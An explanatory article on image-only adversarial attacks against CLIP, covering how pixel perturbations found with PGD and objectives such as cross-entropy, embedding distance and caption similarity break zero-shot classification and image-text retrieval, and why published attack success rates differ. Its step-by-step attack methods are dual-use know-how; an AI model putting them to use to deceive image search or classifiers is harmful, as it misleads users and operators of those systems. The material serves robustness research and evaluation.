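# Image-only adversarial attacks on CLIP: success rates in zero-shot classification and image-text retrieval

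## How does CLIP match images with text, and what does an image-only attack change?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a machine-learning model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. OpenAI published it in 2021 and released its weights. People have since used it to label images, search photo collections with written queries, and process images within larger vision-language models such as LLaVA.

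An adversarial attack deliberately changes a model's input, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model give a wrong answer. An image-only attack changes only the pixels and leaves captions, search queries and class names as they were. For example, a photograph of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but CLIP labels it as a cat or matches it with a caption about a bus. Researchers have measured how often this happens in classification and in retrieval, which both use the same calculation.

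### Two encoders and one score

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which consists of two neural networks that run separately. The image encoder is either a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, or a Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes the picture as a grid of patches. The text encoder is a Transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. Each encoder ends in a linear projection that outputs a list of numbers called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same length and share a space, so CLIP can compare them directly.

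The comparison is cosine similarity. With $f(x)$ for the embedding of image $x$ and $g(t)$ for the embedding of text $t$, the score is

$$s(x,t)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(t)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t)\|}.$$

Dividing by the lengths leaves only direction. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

These directions get their meaning from training. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained CLIP on them in batches of 32,768. For a batch of $N$ pairs, CLIP computes all $N^2$ scores between the images and the texts. The training loss pushes up the $N$ scores for real pairs and pushes down the other $N^2-N$, which rewards the model for finding the right text for each image and the right image for each text. No term in the loss penalises large changes in a score when a few pixel values change, and random cropping was the only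 variation added to the images during training.

### Classification and retrieval use the same comparison

In zero-shot classification the user writes one short description per class, typically "A photo of a {label}", and CLIP assigns the image to the class whose description scores highest:

$$\hat{c}=\arg\max_{c}\; s(x,t_c).$$

"Zero-shot" means the model has had no training on that set of classes. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of images in a thousand categories, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training pictures. Using the template "A photo of a" instead of bare class names raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 templates added another 3.5.

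The class descriptions stay the same for every image, so users compute their embeddings once and store them. The stored embeddings act as the fixed weights of a linear classifier. *Robust CLIP* (2024), a paper on hardening the image encoder against attacks, notes that with the descriptions fixed, the image encoder alone defines the classifier, so standard attacks on image classifiers apply to it without modification.

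Retrieval uses a collection of real captions or images instead of class descriptions. In text retrieval (TR), which some papers call image-to-text, CLIP ranks captions for a query image. In image retrieval (IR), which some papers call text-to-image, CLIP ranks images for a query caption. *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026) defines the abbreviations TR and IR the other way round.

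| Task | Query | Candidates that CLIP ranks | What an image-only attack alters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot classification | an image | class descriptions | the query |
| Text retrieval (TR) | an image | captions | the query |
| Image retrieval (IR) | a caption | images | the candidates |

Image retrieval is the odd case. The person searching types an untouched query, and the damage sits in the collection being searched.

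Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, point out that CLIP ranks only by embedding similarity. ALBEF and TCL, two other models that often appear in attack studies, first make a shortlist from separate image and text embeddings, much as CLIP does, then re-rank it with a third network, a fusion encoder that processes image and text together. CLIP has no second stage, so an error in the image embedding directly affects the ranking. Later work kept the study's convention of using "CLIP-ViT" for CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder and "CLIP-CNN" for CLIP with a ResNet-101 image encoder.

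### The test collections and R@k

Nearly all the retrieval figures come from two public datasets of captioned photographs. Flickr30K contains 31,783 images and MSCOCO 123,287, with about five human-written captions per image. Attack studies use only the test portions: 1,000 images and 5,000 captions from Flickr30K, and 5,000 images and roughly 25,000 captions from MSCOCO. (The exact MSCOCO count is 25,010, according to *ELIP* (2025), a paper on image search.)

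The usual measure is recall at $k$, written R@k: the share of queries for which a correct match appears among the top $k$ results. *HADA* (2023), a retrieval paper, treats each query as a plain hit or miss and averages over all of them. If $Q$ is the set of queries and $p_q$ is the position of the best-placed correct match for query $q$, this comes to

$$R@k=\frac{|\{q\in Q:\ p_q\le k\}|}{|Q|}.$$

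Each caption has exactly one correct image, but each image has five correct captions. *Deep Learning Applied to Image and Text Matching* (2016) lists several ways researchers have handled this, including counting only the first caption, picking one at random, and accepting any of the five. Accepting any of the five makes text retrieval more lenient, and an attacker then has to push all five captions out of the top $k$ to cause a miss. In image retrieval, the attacker has to push only one image out of the top $k$.

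Radford and colleagues tested CLIP without any attack and measured an R@1 of 88.0% for text retrieval and 68.7% for image retrieval on Flickr30K. On MSCOCO, which has a larger pool of candidates, the figures were 58.4% and 37.8%. These results come from their best model, a ViT-L/14 run at higher resolution, which is considerably larger than the encoders in the attack studies. Even this model ranks a wrong image first for more than six in ten MSCOCO captions. Papers differ on whether to count such queries in an attack's success rate.

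### A small shift that reverses the order

CLIP picks the highest-scoring match, so an attacker only needs to close the gap between the top two scores, not make the image embedding meaningless.

The following numbers are illustrative. A photograph scores 0.30 with its correct caption and 0.27 with a wrong one, and the two captions have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with each other. Write $v$ for the image embedding, $r$ for the right caption's and $w$ for the wrong one's, all scaled to length 1. The correct caption's lead is

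$$v\cdot r - v\cdot w = v\cdot(r-w)=0.03.$$

To erase the correct caption's lead, the attacker has to move $v$ in the direction opposite to $r-w$, a vector of length $\sqrt{2-2\times0.7}\approx0.77$. A step of about 0.05 in that direction lowers the correct caption's score by 0.02, to 0.28, and raises the wrong caption's score by 0.02, to 0.29. This reverses their order while turning the image embedding by only about three degrees.

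The same step looks larger in classification, because CLIP converts scores into probabilities. It divides each score by a small number, the temperature, and then applies a softmax. *ATAC* (2025), a paper on defending CLIP, gives 0.01 as the typical temperature. With only these two candidates, a lead of 0.03 gives the right answer a probability of about 95%, which falls to about 27% after the shift. Retrieval can skip this conversion because it never changes the order of the candidates.

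The outcome in this example also depends on the measure. The correct caption has dropped from first place to second, which is a miss at R@1 but still a hit at R@5. If another of the photograph's own five captions scored 0.295 after the shift, text retrieval would also count a hit at R@1, and the attack would have failed. Image retrieval is less lenient, because the photograph's score for its own caption has dropped from 0.30 to 0.28, and any other picture that scores 0.29 for that caption now ranks above it.

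### How much the attacker may change, and with what access

A three-degree turn would be no great feat if the attacker could repaint the picture. Studies therefore set a perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$. The attacker replaces the image $x$ with $x+\delta$, where no single entry of $\delta$ may exceed $\varepsilon$ in size:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 2/255 lets each value change by at most two steps up or down. Changes this small are hard to see, but an image at CLIP's common input size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, and the attacker chooses the direction of change for each one. The small effects add up because the changes are all chosen to move the embedding the same way.

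Budgets vary between studies. *Backdoor as Probe* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending CLIP's zero-shot classifier, uses 1/255 by default. Zhang and colleagues attacked retrieval with 2/255, and the two-stage attack of 2026 allows 8/255. Most of these studies use projected gradient descent (PGD) to find a good $\delta$ within the budget. PGD adjusts the image in small steps and clips the total change whenever it exceeds the limit.

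The pattern of $\delta$ matters far more than its size. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) filtered progressively more fine detail out of 1,000 ImageNet images and measured how far each embedding moved. Embeddings of images with random Gaussian noise of up to 4/255 moved almost exactly as those of clean images did. Embeddings of images attacked with a budget of only 1/255 moved abruptly once the fine detail was gone, so the attack relied on fine-grained patterns. When Nie and colleagues confined the attack to coarse, slowly varying patterns, it needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as fine patterns did at 2/255, and the resulting images were visibly wavy.

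Attacks are also limited by the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the victim model's weights and can compute how each pixel affects the score. This is a strong assumption for most private systems but a mild one for the original CLIP, whose weights anyone can download. In a transfer attack, the attacker cannot inspect the victim, so they compute the noise on another model, the surrogate, and hope it also works on the victim. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, test both on CLIP, as well as attacks that send the victim many queries and use only its answers. They also test typographic attacks, which mislead the model with readable words placed in the picture rather than with the faint pixel noise discussed here.

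### The changed input and the guidance

Attacks on image-text models also differ in which input they change. An image-only attack changes pixels, a text-only attack changes the caption or query, and a joint attack changes both the image and its text. For their text-only attacks, Zhang and colleagues altered a single word or word fragment, while *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) altered one or two characters of a search query.

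An image-only attack changes the image and leaves the test captions as they were. The attacker can still use captions as guidance, which is the information used to compute the change to the image.

Some image-only attacks use no text, so an attacker can run them without knowing the class list or captions. Zhang and colleagues' attack on CLIP pushes the altered image's embedding away from the original's, in any direction. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) describes a similar label-free attack that maximises the distance between the two embeddings.

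The usual attack on zero-shot classification requires more knowledge because it uses the true label and its text description to search for the pixel change that most increases the classifier's error. *Hiding-in-Plain-Sight (HiPS) Attack on CLIP for Targetted Object Removal from Images* (2024) uses two captions, one describing the picture and the other describing the same scene without a chosen object. The attack lowers the image's score with the first caption and raises it with the second. It alters only the pixels, but the text almost entirely determines how.

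*Set-level Guidance Attack* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pushes an image away from all its captions at once. Noise that drives the image away from only one of its five captions may leave it close to another, particularly on a model other than the one used to compute the noise. The full method is a joint attack because it alters the captions too. But someone who kept only the altered image and tested it against the original captions would be running an image-only attack with heavy guidance from text. Classifying a published result therefore requires checking which inputs the testers replaced, as well as reading the description of the method.

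Guidance can also make the noise depend on a particular wording. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed noise for images from six animal classes, using the single template "A photo of a {label}" as guidance. Every attacked image scored lower against that template than its clean original did. When they switched to richer class descriptions written by a language model, the score fell for only 64.8% of the images. With a third measure, which compares cropped parts of the image with those descriptions, it fell for 28.6%, though the cropping may account for some of the difference. These percentages are not success rates, because an image can score lower and still be labeled correctly. They do give defenders some reason to vary the text, and attackers some reason to compute the noise against more than one description.

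## What does "attack success rate" count, and why do published figures disagree?

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues attacked CLIP-ViT with image-only noise and reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 26.28% for image retrieval on MSCOCO. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On Success and Simplicity*, reported 86.62% for the same task and model, with the same pixel budget of 2/255. Most of that gap comes from how the rates were calculated, as the two groups almost certainly used different denominators.

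### Four ways to score one attack

Suppose testers run a set of queries $Q$ twice, once with clean images and once with attacked ones. Let $H$ be the queries that the model gets right the first time and $H'$ those it gets right the second time. In classification a query is an image to label. In retrieval it is an image or a caption, and "right" means that a correct match appears in the top $k$. Three measures follow:

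$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{|H'|}{|Q|},\qquad \text{drop}=\frac{|H|-|H'|}{|Q|},\qquad \text{ASR}=\frac{|H\setminus H'|}{|H|}.$$

The set $H\setminus H'$ contains the queries that CLIP got right before the attack and wrong after it. In retrieval, "robust recall" is the natural name for the first measure.

A model with a clean recall of 80% on 1,000 queries starts with 800 hits. If an attack turns 600 of those hits into misses and the 200 original misses remain misses, robust recall is 20%, a drop of 60 percentage points. The ASR is 600/800, or 75%.

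Some papers use ASR for a fourth measure. *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* (2025), a paper on generating images that fool recognition software, divides the number of images that mislead the model by the number of adversarial images generated. If testers attack every image, including those the model already got wrong, this is the model's overall failure rate, which in the example is 80% with the attack and 20% without it. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) explains that testers usually attack only images the model first classified correctly, so that every failure is caused by the attack.

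An ASR can reach 100% on any model, but a drop in accuracy or recall cannot exceed the clean score. If clean recall is 33%, even a perfect attack lowers it by only 33 points.

Converting between them takes one more quantity. Write $C$ for clean recall, $A$ for robust recall and $G$ for the share of all queries that the attack happens to turn from wrong to right. Then

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{C-A+G}{C}.$$

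When $G$ is zero, the ASR equals the drop in recall divided by clean recall, which here is 60/80, or 75%. If the attack also accidentally corrected 30 of the 200 wrong queries, robust recall would be 23%, the drop would be 57 points, and the same calculation would give 71.25%, even though the attack still defeated 75% of the original hits. This calculation therefore gives a lower bound on the ASR. Accidental corrections should be rare in classification, where the attacker computes the noise to increase the error. They are more likely in retrieval, where an attack can shift many competing scores at once.

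### Testing the explanation on the published figures

Ren and colleagues define their measure as the proportion of originally correct matches that no longer rank in the top $k$ after the attack. Lu and colleagues, who published the Set-level Guidance Attack in 2023, define ASR as "the percentage of attacks that only produce successful adversarial examples", which does not specify the denominator. Their evaluation commands load a file of the clean model's rankings, which a script needs to identify the initially correct matches. This suggests that they also use those matches as the denominator, but the commands alone do not prove it. Zhang and colleagues label their results "attack success rate" and give no formula.

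If Zhang and colleagues reported drops in recall, dividing their figures by CLIP's clean recall should bring them close to the later ones. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), a paper on newer image-text encoders, lists the clean R@1 of CLIP with the same ViT-B/16 encoder, which can be used as the divisor.

| Image-only attack on CLIP-ViT, R@1 | Zhang and colleagues, as published | Clean recall, from Tschannen and colleagues | Published figure ÷ clean recall | Later ASR |
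|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K, TR | 56.20% | 81.9% | 68.6% | 70.92% (Lu and colleagues), 69.57% (Ren and colleagues) |
| Flickr30K, IR | 43.68% | 62.1% | 70.3% | 78.61% (Lu and colleagues), 74.94% (Ren and colleagues) |
| MSCOCO, TR | 41.34% | 52.4% | 78.9% | 83.86% (Ren and colleagues) |
| MSCOCO, IR | 26.28% | 33.1% | 79.4% | 86.62% (Ren and colleagues) |

The conversion reduces the MSCOCO image-retrieval gap from 60 points to 7. All four converted figures are also lower than the later figures, as expected if they are minimums.

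The decimals are stronger evidence. Text retrieval on Flickr30K uses 1,000 query images, so any share of all queries must be a multiple of 0.1%. Every figure that Zhang and colleagues report for this task on CLIP-ViT is such a multiple (56.20, 49.90, 42.20 and so on). The later figures are not, but they fit a denominator of 815. The 70.92% that Lu and colleagues report is 578/815, and their R@1 figures for three other attacks on the same model, 28.34%, 79.75% and 93.25%, are 231/815, 650/815 and 760/815. The 69.57% from Ren and colleagues is 567/815. A model with 815 hits in 1,000 queries has a clean recall of 81.5%, close to the 81.9% that Tschannen and colleagues list.

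So Zhang and colleagues divided by all queries, and the later groups divided by initial hits. The 2022 figures can't be plain failure rates rather than drops, because CLIP-ViT already misses about 67% of MSCOCO captions at R@1 without an attack, and a failure rate of 26.28% would mean that the noise had improved the search. Zhang and colleagues may have counted lost hits over all queries without subtracting accidental gains, which would differ slightly from the drop but have the same maximum.

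Their strongest results, from the joint method Co-Attack, nearly reach that ceiling. On MSCOCO, it scores 50.98% for text retrieval and 32.31% for image retrieval, against clean recalls of 52.4% and 33.1%. Dividing by clean recall converts these scores to 97.3% and 97.6%, close to the 97.86% and 98.22% that Ren and colleagues measured when they ran Co-Attack. Without the conversion, comparing 32.31% with 98.22% would make the attack seem about three times as strong in the second test.

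### The points that remain

After conversion, the figures still differ by one or two points for text retrieval on Flickr30K and by about five to eight points in the other three rows. At least three things could contribute to these differences.

One possibility is that the attack accidentally corrects some of CLIP's mistakes. For image retrieval on MSCOCO, a drop of 26.28 points leaves a robust recall of about 6.8%. If roughly a third of those remaining hits were captions that CLIP had matched wrongly before the attack, $G$ would be 2.4 points and the ASR would be 86.6%. Nobody has published a count of these corrections, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

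The converted figure also depends on the divisor, which is CLIP's clean recall. Radford and colleagues found that putting "a photo of" in front of each caption raised CLIP's R@1 by 1 to 2 percentage points. If Zhang and colleagues' copy of CLIP had a clean image-retrieval recall of 31.1% on MSCOCO instead of 33.1%, their 26.28% would convert to 84.5% instead of 79.4%.

The step size also differs. All three groups used PGD with ten steps, but Lu's and Ren's groups moved each pixel value by 0.5/255 per step, while Zhang and colleagues give a step size of "1.25" with no unit. If they meant 1.25/255, their noise could reach the 2/255 limit in two steps instead of four. A larger step makes the search coarser and can raise or lower the success rate.

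The step size probably made little difference, at least for text retrieval on Flickr30K at R@10, where Zhang and colleagues report 42.20%, Lu and colleagues 42.28% and Ren and colleagues 41.77%. These figures can be compared without conversion because clean recall on this task is close to 100%, which makes a drop in recall almost the same as an ASR. (The decimals reported by Lu and Ren's groups fit a denominator of 984, or 98.4% clean recall.) Studies with the same stated settings can also differ by a few points. For image retrieval on Flickr30K, Lu and colleagues report 78.61% and Ren and colleagues 74.94%, both with a budget of 2/255 and ten steps of 0.5/255.

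### How the rank cut-off changes the figure

A match that the attack pushes from first place to fourth is still a hit at R@5, so in white-box tests on CLIP-ViT the image-only ASR falls as the cut-off loosens:

| Dataset and task | Source | R@1 | R@5 | R@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K, TR | Lu and colleagues | 70.92% | 50.05% | 42.28% |
| Flickr30K, IR | Lu and colleagues | 78.61% | 60.78% | 51.50% |
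| MSCOCO, TR | Ren and colleagues | 83.86% | not given | 66.22% |
| MSCOCO, IR | Ren and colleagues | 86.62% | not given | 69.56% |

The denominator also changes along each row. For Flickr30K text retrieval, the rate is 578 losses out of 815 initial hits at R@1 and 416 out of 984 at R@10. The additional 169 queries are those whose highest-ranked correct caption started between second and tenth place.

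Attack success rates drop less at R@10 on MSCOCO than on Flickr30K, probably because MSCOCO's candidate pool is five times as large. More candidates score just below a given photograph, so a small loss in its score lowers its rank further.

Measured as a drop in recall, the same attack can appear stronger as the cut-off loosens. The MSCOCO image-retrieval drops from Zhang and colleagues rise from 26.28% at R@1 to 40.79% at R@5 and 44.47% at R@10. They rise because clean recall increases steeply with the cut-off, leaving more hits to lose, not because the attack is better at pushing images out of the top ten than out of first place. *Multi-Grained Vision Language Pre-Training* (2021) reports clean recall of 37.8%, 62.4% and 72.2% on the same task for a larger version of CLIP. Dividing 44.47 by 72.2 gives about 62% of hits lost at R@10, well below the converted 79.4% at R@1. The true R@10 figure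 for CLIP-ViT is probably somewhat higher, because the smaller model should have lower clean recall, but the converted figures still fall as the cut-off loosens, as they do in the later studies.

The cut-off matters most for weak attacks. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) tested Co-Attack on MSCOCO text retrieval with a budget of 8/255, computing the noise on CLIP-ViT. Against CLIP-ViT itself, the ASR fell from 88.78% at R@1 to 70.98% at R@10. Against ALBEF, which wasn't used to compute the noise, it fell from 26.35% to 7.20%, so most of the R@1 successes against ALBEF had moved the right caption only a few places. The 88.78% is lower than the 97.86% that Ren and colleagues measured for Co-Attack with a quarter of the pixel budget, so a larger budget does not reliably mean a higher ASR when the figures come from different papers.

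### Why five captions make text retrieval harder to defeat

*CyCLIP* (2022), a paper on training CLIP-like models, notes that text retrieval is easier than image retrieval because each image has five correct captions. The five captions also make text retrieval harder to attack, because the noise has to push the image away from all of them.

Lu and colleagues measured the difference on ALBEF with Flickr30K. When they computed the noise without captions, the attacked image failed to match a single specified caption in 83.3% of cases and failed to match any of its captions in 74.6%. On average, an image's highest-ranked caption ended up around rank 600 and its lowest-ranked around rank 2,200. Even rank 600 is far outside the top ten, so the attack usually succeeds on the model that the attacker used to compute it.

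The extra captions affect the two measures in opposite ways. They raise clean recall in text retrieval (81.9%, against 62.1% for image retrieval on Flickr30K), which leaves more room for a drop. They also make individual hits harder to overturn, which lowers the ASR. Text retrieval therefore looks more fragile in Zhang and colleagues' figures (56.20% for text retrieval, 43.68% for image retrieval), while image retrieval looks more fragile in Lu and colleagues' figures for the same model and dataset (70.92% for text retrieval, 78.61% for image retrieval). The ASR is the better measure of how likely an attack is to defeat a search that currently works, and it is higher for image retrieval.

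### How many images does the attacker control?

In text retrieval, the attacker alters the query image and leaves the captions in the collection unchanged. A published ASR therefore applies fairly directly to someone who controls only the query image. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) used a similar setup for image-to-image search, adding noise of up to 4/255 to the query image.

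Image retrieval is different because the altered images are the collection being searched. The benchmarks appear to rank every caption against one gallery in which all the images have been attacked, though this is an inference. They score all the test captions. Flickr30K has 5,000, five for each of its 1,000 test images, so testers must attack every image to produce the figure. They could still place each attacked image in turn among 999 clean ones, but Ren and colleagues mention no such step when they describe their metrics. Lu and colleagues also report separately on a setting in which the attacker can reach only the query data, which implies that their main tests allow access to the candidates too.

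Few real attackers could do that to a search engine. Someone who controls 10 of the 1,000 Flickr30K images can make at most 50 of the 5,000 captions lose their correct image, which lowers recall by at most one point unless the altered images also displace correct results in other searches. The attack might still hide those ten images very effectively, but a 43.68-point drop requires control of most of the collection.

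An image's rank also depends on whether the other images in the gallery were attacked. For a caption describing a dog on a beach, the correct image competes most closely with other pictures of dogs on beaches. If the whole gallery is attacked, those pictures may also score lower for the caption, which helps the correct image keep its rank. If only one picture is altered, the others keep their full scores, so a small shift may be enough to move it far down the ranking. But when the whole gallery is attacked, the noise may also move some images close to unrelated captions. The published image-retrieval figures could therefore overstate or understate what an attacker with one picture can achieve.

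That attacker may also want to raise or lower a particular picture's rank. For product search by image, Zhou, Niu and colleagues describe a seller who alters a product photograph to raise its rank, or alters a competitor's to lower it. They treat this as a separate problem from altering the query. Lowering a chosen picture's rank resembles the benchmark task in which the competing images are unaltered, but raising it needs a different measure, such as how often the picture reaches the top $k$ for irrelevant searches.

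### What a report must state

For others to compare an ASR with their own, a report needs to give:

- the denominator (all inputs, or only those the model first got right), with the clean accuracy or recall for each task;
- what counts as success: any wrong answer or a chosen one, and for retrieval the direction, the cut-off $k$ and how many captions count as correct;
- the size of the gallery and the share of it that the attacker altered;
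- the exact model and the wording placed around captions or class names;
- which inputs the testers replaced, what guidance the attacker used, and which model supplied the gradients;
- the pixel budget, the number of steps, and the step size with its unit.

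## How is an image perturbation computed for each task?

An attacker must find a pattern within the pixel budget that makes CLIP fail. At 2/255, each of the image's 150,528 colour values can take five whole-number settings, which makes too many combinations to try them all. Attackers instead choose a quantity to raise, called the objective, and follow its gradient. Classification and retrieval studies mostly use the same search procedure, PGD, but with different objectives. The choice of objective alone can change a published success rate by more than 20 points.

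### PGD step by step

Write $x$ for the clean image, $x_k$ for the image after $k$ steps, $L$ for the objective and $\alpha$ for the step size. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, give one step of PGD as

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\big(x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(x_k))\big),$$

where $\Pi$ stands for clipping. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The attacker picks a starting image, either the clean image or the clean image plus random noise within the budget.
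2. The attacker runs the model forward and then backward to get the gradient, which gives, for each colour value, how fast the objective rises as that value rises.
3. Each colour value moves by $\alpha$, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Clipping pulls back any value that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original, and any value below 0 or above 255.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, because the gradient changes as the image changes.

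The sign step keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. For a small change $\delta$, the objective rises by about $\sum_i g_i\delta_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient for colour value $i$. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed $\alpha$ in size, this sum is largest when every value moves the full $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient. With random changes, the terms in the sum mostly cancel out. If all 150,528 gradient entries were equal in size, the aligned pattern would raise the objective by about $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ times the change from a typical random pattern of the same strength.

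With the usual retrieval settings, a budget of 2/255 and ten steps of 0.5/255, a colour value of 100 may end anywhere from 98 to 102. If its gradient keeps the same sign, it can rise to 102 in four steps, and clipping holds it there for the other six. During those six steps, other values are still changing, and this one can fall if its gradient changes sign. A value that starts at 254 reaches the maximum of 255 after two steps, using only half its upward budget. With a random start, a value of 100 could begin at 98 and need eight of the ten steps to reach 102.

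### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

PGD depends on making small changes, such as moving a colour value from 100 to 100.5, whose effects the gradient can roughly predict. An attacker can also compute a gradient for the numbers that represent "dog" inside the text encoder, but a small step along it usually gives numbers that don't correspond to any word.

Text attacks swap words and test the results. The retrieval studies allow one substitution from a list of ten candidates, so a twelve-word caption has about 120 altered versions. An image attack has far more possible changes and can use gradients to choose among them. One forward and one backward pass give the direction in which to change each of the 150,528 colour values, whereas testing the values one at a time would take 150,528 forward passes. Because text is harder to optimise, Zhang and colleagues' joint attack changes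 the text first, then computes image noise to suit the altered text.

### Raising the classification error

In zero-shot classification the standard objective is cross-entropy, which is low when CLIP gives the true class a high probability:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}=-\log p_y,\qquad p_y=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad z_j=\frac{s(x+\delta,t_j)}{T}.$$

Here $y$ is the true class, $t_j$ is the description of class $j$ and $T$ is the temperature. PGD raises $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$, which lowers $p_y$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out its gradient:

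$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{CE}}=-(1-p_y)\nabla z_y+\sum_{j\neq y}p_j\nabla z_j.$$

The first term lowers the true class's score. The second raises the wrong classes' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so it mostly raises the score of the most probable wrong class. This suits an attack that succeeds when any one wrong class scores higher than the true class.

Besides the model, the attacker needs the true label and the full list of class descriptions, including the template around each class name. An attacker without the label can use CLIP's own prediction, which is the true label for every image that CLIP classifies correctly. The class list is harder to replace, because the closest incorrect class on the attacker's list may not be on the user's.

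Cross-entropy is awkward to apply to retrieval because retrieval has no fixed set of classes. An attacker could treat every caption in the collection as a class, but would then need the whole collection and a way to handle five correct captions per image. Zhang and colleagues instead attack the embedding directly.

### Moving the embedding away from its clean value

Attacks that use no text push the attacked image's embedding away from the clean one. Researchers have measured the distance between the two in at least three ways:

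- Xing and colleagues describe an attack that raises the straight-line distance $\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert$.
- Nie and colleagues lower the cosine similarity between $f(x+\delta)$ and $f(x)$.
- Zhang and colleagues raise the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two embeddings.

KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

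An embedding is a list of positive and negative numbers, so it has to become a distribution first. The usual way is to apply a softmax to its entries, which gives $p$ for the attacked image and $q$ for the clean one. Zhang and colleagues' formula leaves this conversion implicit. These "probabilities" serve only to compute a number that is zero when the embeddings match and grows as they separate, and they don't correspond to classes or captions.

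Because the attacker needs only the image and the image encoder, the same noise can serve against a classifier and a search engine.

The starting image matters more here than for cross-entropy. At the clean image, the distance is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero or undefined and a sign step has no direction. A random start avoids this problem. Xing and colleagues, who reuse the straight-line version in a defence, start from uniform random noise.

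### Lowering the similarity to the correct captions

An attacker who has the text can push the image away from it. For $M$ correct captions $t_1,\dots,t_M$, the objective is

$$L_{\mathrm{cap}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{M}s(x+\delta,t_i).$$

When $M=1$ and the text is a class description, this is the "cross-modal" attack that Nie and colleagues run on classification. With about five captions per image, it is the core of Lu and colleagues' 2023 formula. Their version uses altered captions and adds resized copies of the image to help the noise work on other models.

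The attacker needs to know the correct captions but not the wrong ones. Someone who uploads a photograph with its caption would realistically know them, but someone who alters a query photograph may have to guess what the captions in the collection look like.

Lu and colleagues measured the benefit of using several captions on ALBEF. When Co-Attack computed the noise with a single caption, the image failed to match that caption in 89.6% of cases but failed to match any of its captions in only 80.6%. With several captions, the figures rose to 98.2% and 97.2%.

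### Why ignoring the text can understate the danger

A long move at right angles to $r-w$, the difference between the correct caption's embedding and a wrong one's, leaves the order of the two captions as it was. The illustrative photograph from earlier, whose correct caption leads by 0.03, shows how much direction matters:

| Direction in which the image embedding moves | Turn needed to erase the lead |
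|---|---|
| From the correct caption towards the wrong one | about 2° |
| Away from the correct caption only | about 6° |
| A typical random direction that happens to reduce the lead | about 41° |

Moving away from the correct caption is less efficient than moving in the direction given by cross-entropy, because the two captions are similar and their scores fall together. The last row assumes an embedding of 512 numbers, the length that CLIP's ViT-B/16 produces. Half of all random directions would increase the lead rather than reduce it.

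A real attack on the embedding does better than the last row suggests. Any of thousands of wrong captions might overtake the right one in a search, and PGD finds directions in which the encoder is unusually sensitive. But the objective still rewards movement that has no effect on the result. For example, doubling the embedding's length would greatly increase the straight-line distance without changing any cosine similarity.

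The retrieval results fit this explanation. Lu and colleagues reported an image-only ASR of 70.92% for CLIP-ViT in text retrieval on Flickr30K at R@1, using noise computed without captions. Co-Attack's objective, which also pushes the image away from one caption, raised this to 87.73%, and Lu and colleagues' multi-caption objective raised it to 94.11%. The differences were larger at R@10, where the three figures were 42.28%, 72.05% and 83.64%. The resized copies may account for part of the increase from one caption to several. Even so, the attack without captions failed on 29% of the queries that CLIP originally got right, and most of those failures came from the choice of objective, since noise of the same size could defeat most of those queries.

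With a larger perturbation budget and more steps, the choice of attack objective can make little difference to an undefended model's accuracy. When Wang and colleagues attacked CLIP on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255 and 50 steps, accuracy fell to between 0.0% and 0.1% whether the attack used the correct text, aimed at a chosen wrong class or ignored text.

### Aiming at a chosen answer

The attacks so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer will do. A targeted attack tries to produce a particular wrong answer $y^*$. In classification, PGD raises the log-probability of the target class, and in retrieval it can raise the target caption's lead over a correct one:

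$$L_{\mathrm{target}}=\log p_{y^*}\qquad\text{or}\qquad L_{\mathrm{target}}=s(x+\delta,t^*)-s(x+\delta,t).$$

The attacker has to know the wording of the target. For classification, the attacker also has to know the other class descriptions, because they appear in the denominator of $p_{y^*}$.

Targeted success is harder to achieve. An untargeted attack using cross-entropy can push the image towards whichever wrong class is closest, but a targeted attack has to raise one particular class above every other, including classes that started much closer to the image. A targeted attack can therefore miss its target and still cause a mistake. Wang and colleagues report accuracy after a targeted attack, which every wrong label lowers, whether or not it was the target. A targeted success rate should count only the cases in which CLIP predicts the target class.

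### Better searches: APGD and AutoAttack

An attack with a good objective can still produce a poor result if the search stalls. Croce and Hein found that PGD's progress levels off after a few steps unless the step size is very small, which doesn't give better final results either. The number of steps therefore doesn't reliably indicate an attack's strength.

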